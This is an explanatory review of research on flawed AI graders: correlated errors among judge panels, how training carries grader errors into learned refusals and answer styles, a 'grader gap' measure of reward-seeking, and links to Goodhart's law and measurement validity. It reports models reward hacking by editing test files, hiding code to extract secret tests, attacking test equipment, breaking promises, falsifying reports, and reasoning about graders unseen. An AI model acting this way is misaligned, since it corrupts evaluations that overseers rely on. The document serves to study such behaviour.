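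Random choice is a weak baseline for how often wrong answers should match, since people also tend to fall for the same tempting option. But a tempting option can defeat a majority vote whatever makes it tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of them.

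Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable, using 130 models and a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71 percent of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right 51 percent of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model only 41 percent.

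Researchers have since calculated the effective number of independent judges in whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

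Some of these items are ambiguous, and the judges may have had a defensible reading that most people didn't share. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Hard items didn't account for much of the panel's shortfall either.

*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared ten judges built from small open-weight models with a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

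| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of such judges could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The correlation of 0.6 in the five-judge example is therefore high for language models in general, but close to the value for the three strongest judges. Those judges were each about 92 percent accurate, compared with 63 percent for the open-weight ones, so they made fewer mistakes, but they shared more of the ones they made.

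An effective number measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how many they make. Eleven judges that each tossed a coin would have an effective number of eleven. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the combined panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any of them alone.

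### What could serve as an outside anchor?

To detect a shared error, developers need an outside measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to the panel's. It might be an exact check of an answer, a trusted document or the judgment of human experts.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested how trusted documents affect a panel of three small judges. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, including some that the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name. Without documents, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when the number was wrong, and 18 times as often when the name was wrong. Sending only disputed claims for further checking would have missed all of these unanimous errors. When the same judges saw a trusted reference beside each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one, because they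 could compare two texts instead of relying on memory.

A reference helps only if the judge uses it properly. Su's judge was given the right answer and still approved wrong answers that had the right formatting. Zhou and Lin's false claims did not come from a policy trained against the judges, so their result doesn't show that references would still help against such a policy. References can also be poor. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search to find them, the panel accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

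Developers can instead check a sample of the panel's decisions by hand. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and their own methods needed about 100 labelled examples. The sample should include decisions on which the judges agree. If a panel is wrong on 9 percent of its unanimous decisions, as Kohli's was, checking 100 of them would typically reveal between 6 and 12 errors. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to rule out a rate of 0.02 percent.

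Human labels fail as an anchor when people like the same irrelevant features as the judges. This is a real risk, because Chen and colleagues could predict many human votes from surface features alone. Labels from other models carry a more direct risk. Kohli avoided RewardBench2 because some of its reference labels depend on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, which could hide errors that judges from those families share. Hossain and colleagues took their main examples from that benchmark, so their correlation of 0.56 is less certain. However, the same three judges had a correlation of 0.60 on a separate set of safety comparisons.

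Exact checks avoid the tastes that graders share, but they exist for only some tasks and may not distinguish between the answers. Afrin and Shihab tried to use the test suites of a programming benchmark as an anchor, but every program their small model wrote failed, so the tests couldn't show which one a judge should have preferred.

An anchor whose errors are unrelated to the panel's can still mislead if those errors are large. If an expert accidentally marks an answer 3 points too low, every judge on the panel appears to have overrated it by 3 points, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two anchors can solve this problem if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. The developer measures the panel's errors against each anchor and calculates the covariance between the two sets of results. Each anchor's mistakes affect only one set,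 so on average they add nothing to the covariance. In a simulation where the panel's true error variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy anchor and 0.623 with two.

Finding two such anchors is harder outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was on the panel. The two models' rankings of answers to school mathematics problems correlated at 0.42. On open-ended requests, where no exact check exists and developers depend most on judges, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one model ranked highly tended to rank slightly lower with the other.

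## What does a model trained by a flawed grader carry over to new tasks?

A model can learn three kinds of lesson from a grader's flaws. It may learn individual answers, as a pupil might memorise a wrong date that her teacher marked as right. It may learn a rule about a kind of question or a form of answer, as a pupil might stop attempting geometry because the teacher marks it harshly, or write at length because long answers get more marks. Or it may learn a general tendency to do what graders reward, like a pupil who studies each new teacher's tastes and writes to suit them.

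Answers learned for individual questions do little harm after training, because the model rarely sees those questions again. A learned rule affects every new question of the same kind, and a general disposition could affect any task the model expects to be graded.

### Wrong answers that stay with their own questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) looked for one-off answers and rules in 814 training runs. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

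Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five judges not much larger than the policies, a much stronger judge, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

On the training questions, a judge approved wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The policy had learned wrong answers that suited that judge in particular. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9 percent of the effect carried over.

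An artificial grader approved a fixed but arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After the policy trained against this grader, the grader approved 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it approved 35 to 36 percent, about the rate expected by chance.

The policies seem to have memorised these answers one at a time. When the untrained model gave a particular wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, that answer became the trained policy's final one in 21 to 26 percent of cases if the grader approved it, and in 0.5 percent if it didn't. The effect grew when training repeated the same questions, but hardly at all when training lasted longer without more repeats.

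Correct verdicts also mostly failed to improve answers to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which abstained equally often by skipping the questions on which its 32 attempts disagreed most. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with the strong judge scored 0.3 above it. The researchers estimate that information from a grader corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. A reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and no grader is present to select among the policy's answers to a new question.

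Training with a lenient judge still did some harm on new questions, because the model never learned to abstain. After training with one such judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

To teach the policies to abstain, Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was right, and they raised the pass mark until the judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. For one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, an answer needed a probability above 0.98 to pass, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a probability of 0.96.

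The training questions included 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then asked the trained policy about other former states. It said "I don't know" for 98 percent of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before training, but for only 1 percent of the present-day capitals it had known.

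When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94 percent of the questions about capitals that it had refused to answer, so it had not lost that knowledge.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers built graders that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions. They set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and kept everything else the same. The strict version accepted about 35 percent of answers, and the lenient version accepted about as many as the answer key.

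| Verdicts on the twelve right answers | Former-state capitals refused, lenient grader | Former-state capitals refused, strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 31% |
| Four rejected | not tested | 85% |
| Eight rejected | not tested | 91% |
| All rejected | 90% | 97% |

Each average covers only two or three runs, but the effect is much larger than the variation between runs. With the lenient grader, the three policies whose twelve answers it accepted refused 0, 1 and 13 percent of the capitals, while the three whose answers it rejected refused 79, 93 and 100 percent.

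The training calculation helps explain the result. Suppose the policy answers a question about the Roman Empire eight times, saying "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the grader gives "Rome" 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, the average reward is 0.5/8, or about 0.06. The algorithm then pushes "I don't know" up by about 0.44 and each "Rome" down by about 0.06. Questions about other former states look similar, so the policy learns to refuse those as well. If the grader instead accepts "Rome", the average is about 0.94 and both pushes reverse.

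This is a case of construct-irrelevant difficulty. The policy was supposed to learn to answer when it was probably right, but the grader gave too little reward for right answers on one topic. The policy doesn't need any concept of a grader to learn from this error.

The resulting rule can separate topics much more sharply than the judge's own bias does. At the strict setting, a judge called OLMo rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to answer 89 percent of the time on former states and only 5 percent on present-day ones. At a more lenient setting, the judge rejected 44 percent of the right answers about former states, and the trained Llama refused just 7 percent of the time. Llama seems to have stopped answering questions on a topic if the judge rejected most of its answers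 there, and kept answering otherwise.

A developer who watched only the overall results could easily miss such a loss. With the lenient grader, policies that lost the former-state capitals earned 71.4 points on new questions, compared with 74.1 for those that kept them. The policies that lost them also answered "I don't know" on 6 percent of questions overall, compared with 8 percent for the others.

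Yue and Vance found that questions of the form "In what country is X?" were a second lost category. They tested Llama on new questions that it had answered correctly almost every time before training. Policies trained by strict judges refused 83 percent of these questions, compared with 42 percent for those trained with equally strict random rejections and 3 percent for those trained with the answer key.

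An answer key can cause the same kind of problem. On one of the three sets of questions, the key rejected 37 to 39 percent of right answers because their wording didn't match the key's. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70 percent of new questions, and Qwen2.5-7B said "I don't know" to everything in four of six runs.

### Rewarded length spreads, and a panel shares the blind spot

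The form of an answer also carries over, because a policy can use the same form for any question. One artificial grader approved every right answer and 80 percent of wrong answers that were at least five words long. Training with graders that rewarded length made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In Su's experiment, the headings and bullet points that misled the judge also appeared in answers to questions outside the training set.

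Yue and Vance put different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means none of the effect carried over, and 1 means all of it did.

| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Approved arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
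| Approved wrong answers that other judges didn't | 0.09 |
| Approved wrong answers, including those that judges approve in common | 0.26 |
| Approved long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to particular kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Errors that judges share carry over to new tasks more than errors specific to one judge. Form and question type explain half to two thirds of the shared error, which suggests that judges make the same mistakes partly because they respond to the same visible features, which a policy can also learn.

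A style of answering that a model carries over to new tasks isn't always harmful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. When the researchers audited the new answers, they judged that Llama now got about a third of its previously wrong answers right, although they were generous in a few cases.

A majority vote of five judges didn't stop the policies from refusing questions about the capitals of former states. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when the researchers made it strict enough to accept only 35 percent of answers, it rejected eleven of the twelve right answers from one policy and ten of the twelve from the other. The policies trained with it refused questions about 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. The panel failed because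 its judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases.

A panel might still help by allowing a lower pass mark. If the panel had been set to approve as many wrong answers as single judges do at a moderate setting, it would have rejected only two and four of the twelve, compared with four to eight for the single judges. The researchers didn't train a policy with this more lenient panel, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

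Replacing the judges worked better. Yue and Vance took 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise the grader rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused just 9 and 11 percent of the questions about former-state capitals. On average, they scored within 0.2 points of policies trained with the real answer key, although one model did 3.4 points worse on a set of questions where its confident answers were often wrong.

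These experiments used small models and short answers, and a penalty during training kept each policy close to the original model. Without that penalty, errors may spread further. In one run with a different small model and no penalty, the policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge approved. The researchers also tried open-ended requests, but they couldn't test whether a blind spot would spread because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular topics.

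### Reward-seeking without reward hacking, and the reverse

Unlike these rules, reward-seeking depends on what the model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly such beliefs affect behaviour. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their use of "grader" includes the scorer of an evaluation and a system that monitors a model in use.

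A model can hack its reward without seeking reward, since it may simply have learned to mark every difficult software test to be skipped. A reward-seeking model might never cheat if it believes that its grader rewards honest work. Its behaviour would then look the same as that of a model trying to do what its developers intend.

To tell these two models apart, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, which they could describe in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training) answered 4. But capable models may recognise the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote code in the style that users preferred. Its answer could reflect loyalty to users or a guess about what the real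 evaluators would reward.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through further training rather than through the prompt. Their main experiments concern harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. Neither is better in general, so a well-trained model has little independent reason to use only one.

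The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. Half of each copy's documents described what an automated grader rewards, and the other half described what users, a competing authority, prefer. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. The other learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then did the same programming tasks, which didn't mention these preferences.

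Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account published in July, define the result as a difference between two rates:

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other authority prefers not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, other authority prefers f)

Here f is a feature, such as the use of comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the grader gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means that the two authorities influence the model equally or not at all, and a negative gap means that the other authority influences it more.

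The competing authority is necessary because of a problem the researchers call belief transfer. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

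For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. In the invented example, this gives ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 2.6. On this scale, a feature that appears almost always or almost never can show a large gap even when its percentages differ only slightly.

### The grader gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, taken from a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They tested three features of programming style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. To do this, they separately trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

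On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the competing authority was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations for the growth, including longer reasoning and later checkpoints having learned more from the documents, and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. The other gaps changed little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints learned more, but doesn't rule it out. If a model gave users and the leadership equal weight, learning more from the documents would leave the gap between them at zero while widening any gap that already favoured the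 grader.

They then replaced programming style with honesty. In some documents the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, while other documents reversed these preferences. The test gave the model a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

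| Broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

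### Does learning to cheat make a model seek reward?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks graded by test suites. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the two models' grader gaps for comprehensions on short programming tasks, averaged them over the three competing authorities, and compared them with those of the original models.

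| Model | Original | After learning to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, and a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to it. The larger gaps therefore suggest that the models had learned more than one way of cheating. The difference between the two models also fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward hacking more strongly. Most other tests pointed the same way, but Kimi K2.5's results on the promise-keeping task were unclear or went in the opposite direction.

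Reward-seeking can apparently also grow when a model rarely cheats successfully. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied the same part of o3's training. The model reasoned more and more about how its work would be scored or monitored, yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking across the training tasks stayed very low. A developer who counted only successful hacks could have missed the change.

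### How far can we trust the grader gap?

To check the method on models known to favor a particular authority, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favored the authority it was trained to please. For comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

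The version trained to please users was less consistent. It had moved toward users compared with the original model, but on three of the four sets of tasks it still slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that the training to please users had been the least effective of the three.

The method therefore seems more reliable for tracking changes in reward-seeking than for measuring its absolute level. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than those about users, every model tested with them would appear to favour the grader. That bias can't easily explain why the gap grows from one checkpoint to the next when both are tested with the same documents.

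Most of the reported rates come from a single trained copy. To see how much copies vary, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on overlapping samples of documents. The copies used comprehensions in 82 to 86 percent of their final programs, a small spread compared with most of the gaps. But the samples shared over 80 percent of their documents, so entirely new documents might produce more variation.

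The evidence is also limited because the trend comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The three test versions learned their loyalties from fairly little data, so those loyalties may be too superficial to resemble a disposition that develops over a long training run. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. A small gap may mean that the model is indifferent to the grader, or just that it failed to recall the documents while programming.

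The grader gap also can't show why a model follows the grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might want approval only because it expects developers to change a model that scores badly. The two could have the same gap under supervision but behave very differently when unsupervised.

### What models write about their graders

The chain of thought that many reasoning models write before answering sometimes includes remarks about grading. OpenAI's researchers call this metagaming when it concerns feedback or oversight from outside the prompt's scenario. During the part of o3's training that they studied, the share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Metagaming also increased on a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its broader growth.

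Later training didn't reliably remove metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent on a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent on an impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent on a test of deliberate underperformance. Even the large fall is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

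Models also sometimes target the grader without mentioning it in their chains of thought. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader.

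Developers have begun to examine models' internal activity for this reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes a section on unwritten grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues summarise two later cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

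The Fable 5 experiment comes closest to showing reward-seeking, because changing something inside the model had an effect. The other results concern awareness, and a model can detect that it is being graded without acting on what the grader rewards.

According to Højmark and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that testing setup. These findings are clear evidence of reward hacking, but they don't show whether the model would also follow a grader's arbitrary taste in programming style.

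OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on its reasoning about grading in a way that would undermine the meaning of the test result. The card also reports an experiment in which OpenAI set very hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier prize in the equipment that ran the test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

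This is good evidence that Astra cheats less under those conditions, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking. OpenAI's training penalised cheating on other tasks, so a reward-seeker that had learned about the penalty would also leave the prize alone. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes its written reasoning a less useful guide.

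### One disposition or many habits?

Researchers debating whether human test-wiseness is one skill or several asked whether people who exploit one cue also exploit others. Højmark and colleagues made a similar comparison across models and found that the grader gaps for their three programming features were quite highly correlated, which suggests a general tendency, at least within programming style. But the team had trained some of the models to please particular authorities, so the models probably differed from each other more than those in an ordinary sample would, and that would raise the correlations.

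Test-wiseness also differs from the grader gap in being a capacity, which a pupil may choose not to use. The grader gap measures what a model does with its beliefs, so a model could be very good at working out what graders want and still have a grader gap of zero.

Yue and Vance's models seem to have learned something more like separate habits, each tied to a topic or a form of answer. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Højmark and colleagues, because the training was different. Yue and Vance trained small models on a single type of task for 120 steps, and a simple rule was enough to earn the reward. OpenAI trained o3 on many kinds of task, where working out what each grader rewards may be more useful than any fixed habit.

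*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model that learns enough local shortcuts eventually develops a general disposition to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy transfers to new settings. Redwood's results are consistent with this, since training models to exploit test suites also made them more sensitive to a grader's stylistic preferences. But the paper is a survey of existing research, and neither it nor the Redwood comparison follows a model from its first shortcut to a general disposition.

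Errors that graders share might make this development more or less likely. None of the studies described so far, including those by Yue and Vance and by Højmark and colleagues, varied the share of error that graders have in common and then measured reward-seeking. Yue and Vance did find that shared errors carry over more than errors peculiar to one judge, but they measured particular answers and refusals, not sensitivity to beliefs about the grader.

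A simple example suggests that errors shared by graders could even make reward-seeking *less* useful. Suppose two graders each score half of a policy's answers and give one extra point for their preferred length. If both prefer long answers, a policy that always writes long answers gets the extra point every time and gains nothing by working out which grader it faces. If one prefers long answers and the other short ones, a policy that always writes at the same length earns at most half a point extra on average, while one that can tell the graders apart from context and adapts earns the full point.

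This argument applies only when the graders score separately and the policy can tell them apart. If the developer averages their scores, the opposite preferences cancel and the policy gains nothing from either habit or adaptation. Researchers could test the argument by training copies of one model with different sets of graders, then comparing the copies' grader gaps. The graders would all be equally accurate, but the proportion of errors they share within a set would differ between sets.

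## What does the framework add to reward hacking and Goodhart's law, and where does it stop?

AI researchers usually discuss flawed rewards in terms of reward hacking and Goodhart's law. Both concern the effects of optimizing a score, whereas validity theory starts with what the score means. The two vocabularies overlap a good deal, but each has distinctions the other lacks.

### When is a reward hackable?

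Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, with a proxy, which training actually uses. If J is the average reward that a policy earns, the pair is hackable when two policies π and π′ exist such that:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

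Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one outcome above another that the owner prefers, so some construct underrepresentation seems harmless.

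The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments, across all policies that may choose their actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models choose words by probability, so almost any imperfect reward is likely to be hackable in this sense. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected.

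The definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a less strict alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. The alternative starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The two definitions give different results for the earlier policy with nine units of effort. Its quality fell from 8 midway through training to 6.4 at the highest reward, so its grader was hackable by the strict definition. The grader was not hackable by the other definition, because 6.4 was still above the policy's starting quality of 5.

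Neither definition specifies what is wrong with the proxy. Skalse and colleagues' version is symmetric, so a hackable pair is still hackable when the proxy and the true reward are swapped. Suppose the owner wants all three rooms cleaned but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy then needs added rewards for the other two rooms. If the owner instead wants only the attic cleaned and the proxy rewards all three rooms, the pair is just as hackable, but the repair is to remove the rewards for the other two rooms.

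### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Kind | How the link between score and goal breaks | Closest measurement terms |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that raised them | Random error, irrelevant variance or underrepresentation |
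| Extremal | The search reaches cases where the old relationship fails | Irrelevant variance or underrepresentation, in a new population |
| Causal | Someone acts on the score or its causes | Often construct-irrelevant easiness; none if someone simply sets the score |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the score for its own ends | Any fault in the score, but no term for the agent's goals |

Their simplest model of the regressional effect is a score equal to the goal plus noise. In the earlier example, an output scored 20 points above average and quality accounted for 12 of those points on average, so the regressional effect is the remaining 8. The measurement terms divide those 8 points into 2 for luck and 6 for the grader's preferences.

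Messick's two threats most closely match a subcategory that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Either the score has a cause unrelated to the goal (irrelevant variance), or the goal has a cause unrelated to the score (underrepresentation). They treat these as two forms of one mistake, which can worsen regressional or extremal effects.

An instrument that reads too low in very high winds shows an extremal effect. A grader might also be accurate on ordinary answers and fail on strange ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can discount a high score, as the calculation from 20 to 12 did. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure changes sharply.

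*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a causal Goodhart effect. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by reward then makes them longer but no better. In testing terms, the extra length is a source of construct-irrelevant easiness.

For the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A tester could say that the count included snakes that had never threatened anyone. That describes the fault in the measure but leaves out the breeders, who made it serious.

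### Who brought measurement theory into AI?

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses measurement theory to explain why some computer systems treat people unfairly. One example is software that chose patients for extra medical support programmes in the United States. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest care needs, but the software predicted care costs. Black patients had different past costs from white patients with similar needs, partly because of unequal access to care. In one system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach require a measure to include the properties related to its construct "and only those", which covers both of Messick's threats.

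In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to generative AI. They separate the broad idea people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. For instance, to measure how often a model demeans social groups, researchers would first decide which groups and which patterns of language count, then write instructions for annotators. If the definition leaves out slurs, better annotators won't correct the omission. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what the instrument measures.

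*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark designers deal with validity. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested | 47.8% of those given |
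| Papers that presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. One recommendation is to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Bean and colleagues apply it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty, as in the word-problem test, comes partly from reading comprehension. They suggest assessing how much each skill contributes.

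These three papers concern decision-making systems or the evaluation of models, and none develops the argument for training rewards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer, because it examines the human judgments that developers use to train reward models. The usual method assumes that people have preferences about a model's answers, that the rating task captures them, and that combining the ratings recovers the truth. But people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The labels therefore depend heavily on who supplies them, though this doesn't prove that the remaining labels are more valid.

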